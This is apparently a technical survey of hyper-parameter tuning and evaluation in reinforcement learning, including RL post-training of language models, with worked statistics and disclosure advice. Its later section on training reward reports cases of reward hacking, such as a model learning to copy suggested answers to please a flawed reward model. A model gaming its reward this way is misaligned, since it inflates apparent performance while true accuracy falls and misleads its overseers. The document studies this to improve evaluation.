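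Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, argue that tuning hyper-parameters over an agent's whole lifetime hides the differences between algorithms that researchers want to find. All the algorithms succeeded equally when tuned this way, but those designed for continual learning beat the standard ones when tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime.

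Under the proposed rule, if an experiment lasts n steps, the researcher tests configurations for only k percent of n, selects the best one, and then trains new agents with it for all n steps. With n = 10 million and k = 1, tuning runs last 100,000 steps.

In the 2024 version of the study, standard algorithms fail under this rule. Mesbahi and colleagues tested DQN on a game of catching falling objects, in which two entries of the agent's observation swap places every 10,000 steps, and on a version of CartPole that never resets the agent. After tuning on 1% of the lifetime, DQN's performance collapsed in both, whether they chose the configuration by its average score, its final score or its worst seed.

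CartPole's rules never change, so a changing environment can't be the whole explanation. The short tuning runs favoured settings that learned quickly. In the catching game, they selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole lifetime selected 0.0001. In CartPole, the short runs selected an exploration rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

SAC had similar trouble with a four-legged robot that had to walk for 500,000 steps and then run for another 500,000. Mesbahi and colleagues tuned SAC only at the start of the walking task. The tuned agent learned to walk faster than SAC with default values, but then got worse and learned almost nothing after the switch to running.

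Adding methods that preserve a network's ability to learn often improved these results, though no method worked in every case. Penalising the distance between the weights and their initial values helped most in Jelly Bean World, an endless grid of items whose rewards change every 150,000 steps, but it made SAC perform worse on the robot.

One objection is that the researcher's choice of k can change the ranking. Mesbahi and colleagues used 20% in Jelly Bean World so that the tuning runs would include both sets of rewards. Layer normalisation did fairly well there when they tuned on 1% of the lifetime but poorly at 20%, while CReLU, a modified activation function, improved with more tuning. A paper could report results for several values of k, but the longest tuning runs then take as much compute as tuning over the whole lifetime.

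The Jelly Bean World comparison also used grids of different sizes. The listed values give 48 configurations for plain DQN, 144 for each version with a weight penalty, and 432 for a version with two networks. One of the three penalty strengths appears twice in the list, which may be a misprint. Some of the advantage over plain DQN could come from the larger searches, although trying more configurations doesn't always help when the tuning runs predict later performance poorly.

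The rule makes most sense when the simulation stands in for a deployment that nobody can repeat. If the simulated task is itself the goal, the researcher has no reason to ignore 99% of the available experience.

### Counting the compute used for tuning

A paper may report that an algorithm learns a task in one million steps after a hyper-parameter search that took 81 million. Tang and Zhang argue that sample-efficiency claims should count the steps used in the search. Their measures, described earlier, multiply the best configuration's learning time by the number of configurations searched.

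The measures were applied to GRPO and two versions of PPO on five simulated robots. Here, GRPO compares returns instead of scores for written answers. The simpler version of PPO subtracts the value function's prediction from the return the agent received, and the other version has an additional hyper-parameter, λ. Each hyper-parameter could take one of three values.

| Algorithm | Hyper-parameters tuned | Configurations | Rank by best configuration | Rank after counting the search |
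|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| PPO without λ | 3 | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO with λ | 4 | 81 | 1 | 2 |

GRPO stayed last despite having the smallest grid. In two of the five environments, its best configuration never reached the target return, so its effective sample complexity was infinite. PPO without λ overtook PPO with λ under both measures. The version with λ would have had to learn three times as fast to tie on sample complexity.

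Tang and Zhang conclude that simple algorithms can beat more sophisticated ones when the comparison accounts for tuning. But the two versions of PPO are more similar than this suggests. PPO without λ is equivalent to PPO with λ fixed at 1, because both calculate the same advantages, at least when an episode runs to its natural end.

The re-ranking doesn't include the option of fixing λ at 0.9, which leaves the same 27 configurations. It also omits tuning λ alone, which takes three configurations and was the best single choice in the other experiment. The result is good evidence against searching the full grid of 81 configurations, but it doesn't show that removing λ makes PPO more efficient.

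The measures also count the entire search against a single use of the algorithm. If someone trains 100 more agents with the chosen configuration, and every run is equally long, the version with λ takes 181 runs in total and the version without it takes 127. The version with λ then has to learn only about 1.4 times as fast to tie, rather than three times as fast. The original search hardly matters for a published default that thousands of people reuse.

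### Performance at different search budgets

A graph of expected performance against search budget avoids having to choose one charge for tuning. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed this in *Show Your Work* (2019), a study of language-processing models. The researcher runs a random search of N configurations and sorts their scores from lowest, s₁, to highest, s_N. The estimated best score after trying n configurations is the sum over i of

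sᵢ × [ (i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n ].

The bracketed term is the probability that the ith score is the highest of n random draws with replacement. The researcher can calculate the whole curve from completed runs.

For example, suppose five configurations of a baseline score 1,500, 1,600, 1,700, 1,800 and 1,900, and five of a new method score 200, 400, 1,200, 2,000 and 2,400.

| Configurations tried | Baseline, expected best | New method, expected best |
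|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,240 |
| 2 | 1,780 | 1,720 |
| 3 | 1,820 | 1,970 |
| 5 | 1,858 | 2,198 |

The baseline is the better choice for someone who can try only one or two configurations, and the new method is better for three or more. Reporting only the best scores, 1,900 and 2,400, would hide this. Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossover in a text-classification task, where logistic regression did better than a neural network for budgets of up to about ten configurations.

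The curves still depend on the search ranges, so an inventor who already knows the good region can make a new method look easy to tune. They also have the maximisation bias that comes from noisy scores. With few configurations, drawing with replacement makes the right-hand end of the curve too low. For the new method, it gives 2,198, although the best of all five configurations is 2,400. The formula assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to Bayesian optimisation or to a grid that someone extended after seeing results. If the two algorithms take different amounts of compute per configuration, the horizontal axis should show total steps or hours.

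### The cost of a reliable ranking

It takes many runs to rank algorithms, even without tuning. In *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) measured this for eight algorithms with no hyper-parameters left to set, on 14 small environments. They ran each algorithm about 334,000 times in each environment and treated the results as the ground truth. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several seed counts from 10 to 1,000.

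Ranking algorithms requires confidence intervals that are narrow enough to separate them and that contain the true values at their stated rate. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on the usual resampled intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Even with 100, the intervals were at least 0.15 wide on average, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

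Testing eight algorithms on 14 environments with 100 seeds for each combination takes 11,200 runs. If each run took four hours, one machine would need about five years to finish them, not counting tuning.

These figures apply to an ambitious goal, with intervals that had to allow for 112 combinations of algorithm and environment at once. Comparing one new method with one baseline should need fewer seeds. Fewer seeds were also enough when the algorithms differed widely in performance, and adding environments reduced the uncertainty about overall scores. Still, the three to five seeds common in well-known papers are far too few to rank algorithms that perform similarly.

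Jordan and colleagues suggest that researchers spend more of their compute on finding out how an algorithm works. Of the 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 91% included performance comparisons, but only 35% included experiments on how an algorithm works. For example, they used a small maze to test whether exploration methods improve the policy everywhere or only along the agent's usual route. Starting episodes from rarely visited places improved the policy over a larger part of the maze.

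If an algorithm is so slow that a researcher can run it only once, the researcher can save the agent partway through, continue briefly with each exploration method, and compare the changes. This gives some evidence of how the methods behave at that point in that run, but it can't show which would produce the best agent. A result from a small maze also may not hold for a large network. Jordan and colleagues therefore still see benchmarks as useful for checking whether an idea works outside the controlled experiment.

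### What a paper should disclose

Readers can't correct for unequal tuning unless the paper describes it. A useful account covers the following:

- **The search.** The paper lists each hyper-parameter it varied, with its range and scale, and the source of every fixed value. It gives the number of configurations, the tuning seeds, the steps per run and the environments, so that readers can work out the total budget.
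- **The choice of winner.** It states which score decided, and whether each environment got its own configuration. It lists the test seeds for every algorithm, because Eimer and colleagues warn against comparing a new method's tuning scores with a baseline's test scores.
- **The baselines.** Each baseline gets the same account as the new method. If its values come from another paper, the researcher cites that paper and describes how its authors tuned them, or admits that nobody knows.
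- **Development.** The paper gives a rough count of earlier versions and their runs, and names any environments the researcher tried and dropped.
- **Failed runs.** It reports how many runs diverged or crashed and how they entered the average. If eight of ten runs score 2,000 and two diverge, leaving out the two gives 2,000, while counting them as zero gives 1,600. A run that stopped because of a power cut is different, and the researcher can repeat it with the same seed.
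- **Details of the code.** Anything that affects performance belongs here, such as an opening phase of random actions or the treatment of time limits.

The paper should also claim only what the search supports. After testing 27 configurations, a researcher can report that one algorithm did better than another within the stated ranges and budget. The same search can't show that the baseline fails at every setting, that the new method is insensitive to its hyper-parameters, or that either algorithm has reached its best possible performance.

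Here is an invented example of a poor disclosure:

> We tuned our method with a grid search and used standard hyper-parameters for PPO. Averaged over five seeds, our method outperforms PPO by 18%, which shows that it is more effective and easier to tune.

Readers can't tell how large the grid was, whether the five seeds were also the tuning seeds, or whether the standard values suit these tasks. Nothing in the experiment supports the claim about ease of tuning. An invented account of a better experiment might read:

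> Our method adds one hyper-parameter, β, to PPO. For each algorithm we drew 27 random configurations, with learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003, entropy coefficients from 0.0003 to 0.03, and β from 0.1 to 10 for our method, all on logarithmic scales. Other values came from PPO's published configuration for similar robots. We trained every configuration for one million steps on seeds 0 to 3 on each of robots A, B and C, or 324 runs per algorithm. We chose one configuration per robot by average final return and trained it on seeds 1,000 to 1,019. Before this search, we tried six versions of our method in about 400 runs on robot A. We did no such work on PPO, so the result on A may favour our method. We also tried robot D, where our method did worse than PPO, and report those runs in the appendix. Two test runs of our method and one of PPO diverged, and we scored them as zero. Our method's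 average return was 140 points higher than PPO's on B (95% interval 20 to 260) and 60 points higher on C (−70 to 190). We conclude that our method did better on B with this budget, but the result on C is inconclusive. We did not test whether our method is easier to tune.

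## Tuning language-model training when few full runs are affordable

When the agent is a language model, researchers rarely have the compute to try 27 configurations. Training usually starts from a model that can already solve some of the tasks. A program or another model scores its answers, and GRPO or a similar algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A good configuration may add only a few points of accuracy, and a bad one can leave the model worse than it started.

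Each trial is slow. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 10 hours for a GRPO run on a 3-billion-parameter model and 20 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. Trials in larger studies take longer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours on each of their smaller experiments, or about two days on 80 GPUs.

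Much of this compute goes into generating answers, because the model writes them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs for generation and 16 for updating the weights. But the balance depends on the hardware. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and measured 1,528 tokens per second for generation and 857 for updates, so the updates took longer. Timing both first helps a researcher decide what to cut.

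### Searching on a smaller model

Chen, Xiao and colleagues propose a method called JF-HPO, which does most of the search on a small proxy model from the same family as the target:

1. The software picks a configuration and a training length together, favouring the largest expected improvement per hour.
2. It trains a proxy with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Successive halving decides which configurations get longer runs.
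3. If a configuration earns a longer run, training resumes from its saved checkpoint.
4. The software stops runs that look unhealthy, scores the rest and updates its statistical model.
5. When the search ends, the researcher trains the target with the best configuration for three passes through the data.

The search covers six hyper-parameters: the learning rate (from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵), its schedule, the clip range, a limit on gradient size, the number of answers per prompt, and the weight of a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's current probability to its probability under the starting model.

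A run stops if any of these happens for five consecutive training steps:

- the KL divergence rises by more than 15%;
- the training reward falls by more than 10%;
- the training reward is zero.

If the percentages apply to each step, the KL divergence has at least doubled by the time the run stops, or the reward has fallen by at least 41%. These are strict conditions later in training, but the KL divergence starts at zero, so early on it can double while the model has barely changed. The published algorithm has no grace period to prevent a run from being stopped for this reason. The zero-reward rule can also mislead on a hard task, where a small proxy may get no reward for a while even though the target would learn.

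Every search method had 48 hours. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the target, the reported trial times imply these numbers of trials:

| Method | Typical trial | Hours per trial | Trials in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Full run of the target | 8.80 | 5 |
| BOHB (Bayesian optimisation with Hyperband) | Partial run of the target | 2.20 | 21 |
| JF-HPO | Mostly partial runs of the proxy | 0.59 | 81 |

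If the final run of the target counts towards the 48 hours, JF-HPO can run about 66 proxy trials. It tests fewer than 66 configurations, because each continuation of a configuration counts as another trial. Five random configurations have only a 23% chance of including one from the best 5% of the search space, while 40 have an 87% chance. Testing more configurations helps only if the proxy ranks them much as the target would.

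The reported accuracies, averaged over two mathematics tests and two multiple-choice tests, favour JF-HPO:

| Target | Published recipe | Random search | BOHB | JF-HPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.63% | 64.80% | 71.79% | 72.97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.92% | 77.58% | 78.13% | 79.65% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 81.19% | – | – | 82.85% |

The abstract reports relative improvements of 5.8% to 111.6% over the published recipe, but that range comes from Llama alone. The largest is on MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 22.99% with the published recipe to 48.64%. For Qwen 3 14B, the relative gains were only 1.7% to 2.3%. The comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so readers can't tell whether the published recipe improved Llama only slightly or made it worse.

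JF-HPO's advantage over BOHB is less certain. On MATH with Llama, the two methods differ by 0.02 percentage points, or one problem in 5,000, and BOHB did better on MATH with Qwen 2.5. Removing the proxy from JF-HPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 88.17% to 86.88%. That drop is roughly one standard error of the difference for a test of about 1,320 questions, without counting variation between training seeds. The paper does not give the number of seeds.

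The paper also names a training set and a test set but no validation set, and doesn't say which questions the software used to score each trial. If it used the test questions, the searches had an advantage over the published recipe, which wasn't tuned on them. Retraining the target corrects for a proxy run that scored well by chance, but not for a configuration chosen because it suited those questions. Anyone using the method can avoid the problem by setting aside several hundred training questions to score trials.

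### Does the proxy rank configurations correctly?

Chen, Xiao and colleagues checked this by training both Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five random configurations on GSM8K. The rank correlations were 0.90 by Spearman's measure and 0.80 by Kendall's. With five configurations and no ties, both numbers mean that one neighbouring pair swapped places:

Spearman: 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (5 × 24) = 0.90

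Kendall: (9 pairs in the same order − 1 reversed) / 10 = 0.80

A random order would match at least this well 5 times in 120, or about 4% of the time, so the proxy's ranking probably contains some information about the target's. But the correlations don't show whether the proxy swapped the top two, which would make the search pick the wrong configuration. With such wide ranges, some of the five were probably very poor and easy to rank.

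More worryingly, learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ could look promising on the proxy but harm the larger model, which they attribute to overfitting. In general, hyper-parameters with little effect, such as the KL penalty's weight, transferred better than influential ones, such as the learning rate and the clip range, so the proxy is least reliable for the hyper-parameters that most affect training.

It is safer to use the proxy to eliminate bad configurations and then compare the best few on the target. In the same 48 hours, a researcher could run 30 proxy trials (about 18 hours) and three full runs of the target (about 26 hours). One of those three runs should use a lower learning rate than the one that did best on the proxy.

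### Predicting the learning rate for the full model

For networks trained from scratch, researchers can tune the learning rate on a narrow network and transfer it to a wide one. A pretrained model's width is fixed, so this method doesn't apply. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, propose to keep the model and train only part of it. A language model is a stack of similar layers called blocks. Their method, TipSweep, finds the best learning rate for the last block alone, then predicts the best rate for training k blocks:

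- with a 32-bit copy of the weights, divide the one-block rate by k;
- with 16-bit weights and no 32-bit copy, divide it by √k.

If every block contributes about equally to each improvement, training k blocks at an unchanged rate would have k times the effect of training one, which gives the first rule. With 16-bit weights, rounding also erases many small changes. A lower learning rate makes each change smaller, so rounding erases more of them and a smaller reduction in the rate is enough. For a 32-block model and an illustrative one-block rate of 0.0002, the first rule gives about 0.000006 and the second about 0.000035. The search and the final run need to use the same number format.

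Chen, Villar and Hayou tested the rules mostly on training with fixed datasets, but they also ran GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The best learning rate fell as k^−0.80 with 32-bit weights, compared with the predicted k^−1, and as k^−0.57 with 16-bit weights, compared with the predicted k^−0.5. For all 32 blocks (k = 32), a power of −0.80 means dividing the learning rate by 16 rather than 32, so the first rule could be off by a factor of two. They suggest that noise explains part of the gap, because several neighbouring learning rates did almost equally well.

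TipSweep saves much less in reinforcement learning. With a fixed dataset, the software can compute the frozen blocks' outputs once and reuse them for every learning rate. A search over 20 rates then took about a tenth of the usual GPU-hours, including the final run. In reinforcement learning, each run trains on newly generated answers, so these outputs can't be reused, and the calculated saving is less than threefold. Generation also still needs every block, so if it takes 80% of the compute, cutting the rest to a third saves only 13% of the total.

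The learning rate should also change with the batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO and multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size changed. The model then learned about equally well from the same number of answers with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, whereas keeping the old rate slowed learning. A researcher who tunes with 128 prompts per batch and then moves to 512 should therefore double the learning rate.

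### An agent that changes hyper-parameters between stages

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to run the search. After each training stage, the agent reads the scores, KL divergence and other measurements, then proposes new hyper-parameters and a checkpoint to continue from. It also decides every 15 minutes whether to stop the current run. The resulting schedule has several stages, as in population-based training, but the agent gives reasons for its changes, while population-based training makes random ones.

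They trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. Each of four tasks had 5,000 training, 500 validation and 500 test examples. LLMZero had 16 iterations, while random search and grid search had eight full runs each. The searches selected on validation scores, and these are the test scores:

| Task | Before training | Random search | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|
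| Chemistry | 16.9% | 39.4% | 40.5% |
| Questions about scientific papers | 31.6% | 37.6% | 42.6% |
| Music theory | 51.4% | 74.4% | 82.2% |
| General science | 53.6% | 55.8% | 58.5% |

LLMZero also beat grid search by a relative 6% to 15%. It was allowed twice as many iterations, but this was less of an advantage because the agent stopped most of its runs early. Its searches took 4,159 to 10,013 GPU-hours, compared with 4,543 to 16,846 for the random and grid searches. These are still large budgets, and the main results come from single seeds. With 500 test questions, two accuracies near 50% differ by about three points through chance alone, and only the music result is clearly larger than that.

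The music task also gives the best evidence about where the gain came from. When LLMZero could not chain stages, its score fell to 72.8%, slightly below random search, so in that test the agent was no better than random sampling at choosing one fixed configuration. Its advantage came from continuing to train a model with new settings. Part of that advantage may come from extra training, since the number of passes through the data grew from stage to stage.

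Once a good schedule exists, the agent may not be needed. Fang and colleagues reused the music schedule unchanged on the other three tasks. It scored 41.3% on chemistry and 58.3% on general science, about the same as a new search for each task. On the questions about papers, it scored 36.2%, below the 39.0% of an ordinary fixed recipe. Someone who has compute for only a few runs could try a published schedule as one candidate, alongside a fixed configuration.

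### Forecasting a long run from its first half

Khatri and colleagues try to predict how a run will end by fitting a curve to its early scores. Their formula for the score after C GPU-hours is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the eventual plateau, M is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. The scores come from 1,000 held-out prompts with 16 answers each, every 100 training steps. The fit usually leaves out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise in a less regular way.

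Under this formula, a method that leads early can end up behind. For example, two methods might both start at 0.30 with B = 1. The fast one has a plateau of 0.55 and M = 1,000, and the slow one has a plateau of 0.65 and M = 3,000.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern. Small batches led early but finished behind large ones, and a limit of 14,000 tokens per answer led early but finished behind a limit of 32,000. The Atari settings whose ranking changed in longer runs are an earlier example of the same problem.

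A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted its scores up to 100,000, and curves fitted to 8,000 GPU-hours predicted scores at 16,000. Three repeats of one recipe gave plateaus within 0.015 of each other, so differences below 0.02 were treated as noise. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) later found that forecasts to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but varied more for coding and planning. It also notes that reaching the plateau usually takes far more compute than a small budget allows.

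Curve fitting is of limited use in a small search, because the 1,500 GPU-hours that the fit leaves out would alone take almost eight days on eight GPUs. A smooth curve also can't predict a collapse. The first recipe that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the length limit was cutting off more than 10% of its answers. In a short search, it makes more sense to continue both configurations if the trailing one is still gaining on the leader than to trust a fitted plateau.

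### How much scores vary between seeds

A language model samples its answers at random, so its score depends on the evaluation seed as well as the training seed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each. Accuracy varied across seeds by up to 15% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

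Sampling more answers per problem reduces the variation between evaluation runs, but not enough. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% for identical Qwen3-1.7B weights on the same competition, using three evaluation seeds and eight answers per problem. Averaged over four competitions, the scores were closer together, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%.

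Averaging over benchmarks also reduces the apparent variation between training seeds. The standard deviation across three training seeds was 0.4 to 0.6 points for an average of six mathematics benchmarks in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), and about 0.3 points for an average of 14 benchmarks in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026). By the formula given earlier, detecting a one-point gain takes about four seeds per configuration if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and about 390 if it is 5 points. Four may be too few, because these standard deviations were each estimated from only three seeds.

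The choice of seed can reverse a comparison between two training methods. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on AIME problems. On the seed used for the main experiment, the new method's first-attempt accuracy was 8.6% and GRPO's was 7.6%, but GRPO was ahead on both of the other seeds. When each model had 256 attempts per problem, the new method solved more problems than GRPO on all three seeds.

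*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) saved compute by running each configuration in a 3 × 3 grid once, choosing the best on validation data, and training only that one on five seeds. This took 14 runs per method, whereas training every configuration on five seeds would have taken 45.

### Why the highest training reward can be the wrong choice

Training reward requires no extra computation to measure because the software already calculates it, but choosing the configuration with the highest final reward can be misleading. The reward is often only an approximation of what the researcher wants, and a configuration that learns faster can also learn to exploit the errors in that approximation faster.

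*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a small language model on arithmetic problems with a flawed reward model. Each problem came with a suggested answer, which was right only 30% of the time. The estimated reward rose to 0.959, while true accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318, because the language model had learned to copy the suggestion almost every time. With a KL penalty ten times as large, final accuracy was 0.798. A search that ranked penalties by training reward would probably have chosen the smaller one.

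JF-HPO's stopping rules would not reliably catch this. Its reward-based rules stop a run when the reward is falling or zero, but here the reward rises. Its KL rule helps only if the model moves abruptly away from its starting point.

The mismatch between training reward and answer quality can be less dramatic. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with another language model as the judge, and checked the answers with a panel of stronger judges. Under a weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. In a case from *What Broke & Why*, a search agent's reward stayed near 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

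*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ quickly led to over-optimisation of the reward with an entropy bonus, but was stable with a KL penalty. A learning rate tuned with one regulariser may therefore be unstable with another.

Even when the reward is accurate, comparing configurations by training reward can be unfair, because some settings can change the reward without making the model better or worse. For example, lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely words more often, can raise the reward, while removing easy prompts can lower it. The researcher should instead score every configuration on the same held-out prompts, with the same answer length, sampling settings and answer-checking code.

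The held-out set has to be large enough to keep the margin of error small. *What Broke & Why* describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 questions and 55.6% on 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500. The questions used to select hyper-parameters should also be separate from those used for the final reported results. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) chose GRPO learning rates on 4,500 MATH problems outside the 500 in its reported benchmark, then trained with each selected rate on three seeds.

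The researcher should choose the accuracy measure beforehand, like the statistic. In *What Broke & Why*, training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three. First-attempt accuracy matters more for a system that gives each user one answer, while the share solved within many attempts matters more when a program can check many answers and keep a correct one.

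### One week of compute

Suppose a researcher has one machine for a week (168 hours), a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 hours, and a proxy run takes 80 minutes. These times and the plan below are illustrative.

| Stage | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy model, 18 random configurations | 18 × 80 minutes | 24 |
| Target model, three candidates to half length | 3 × 10 hours | 30 |
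| Best two candidates continued to full length | 2 × 10 hours | 20 |
| Winner and published recipe, two fresh seeds each | 4 × 20 hours | 80 |
| Total | | 154 |

The three candidates are the proxy's best configuration, the same configuration with a third of the learning rate, and the published recipe. The researcher chooses between them on 500 held-out prompts and keeps the test questions for the last four runs. If the published recipe does best, only its two fresh runs are needed, which saves 40 hours.

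If the standard deviation between training seeds is 0.5 points, as in the studies that average several benchmarks, the difference between the two final averages has a standard error of 0.5 points. A two-point gain would then be fairly convincing, but a half-point gain would not. Two runs per configuration are too few to check the standard deviation, so the researcher should report all four scores and say where the standard deviation estimate came from.
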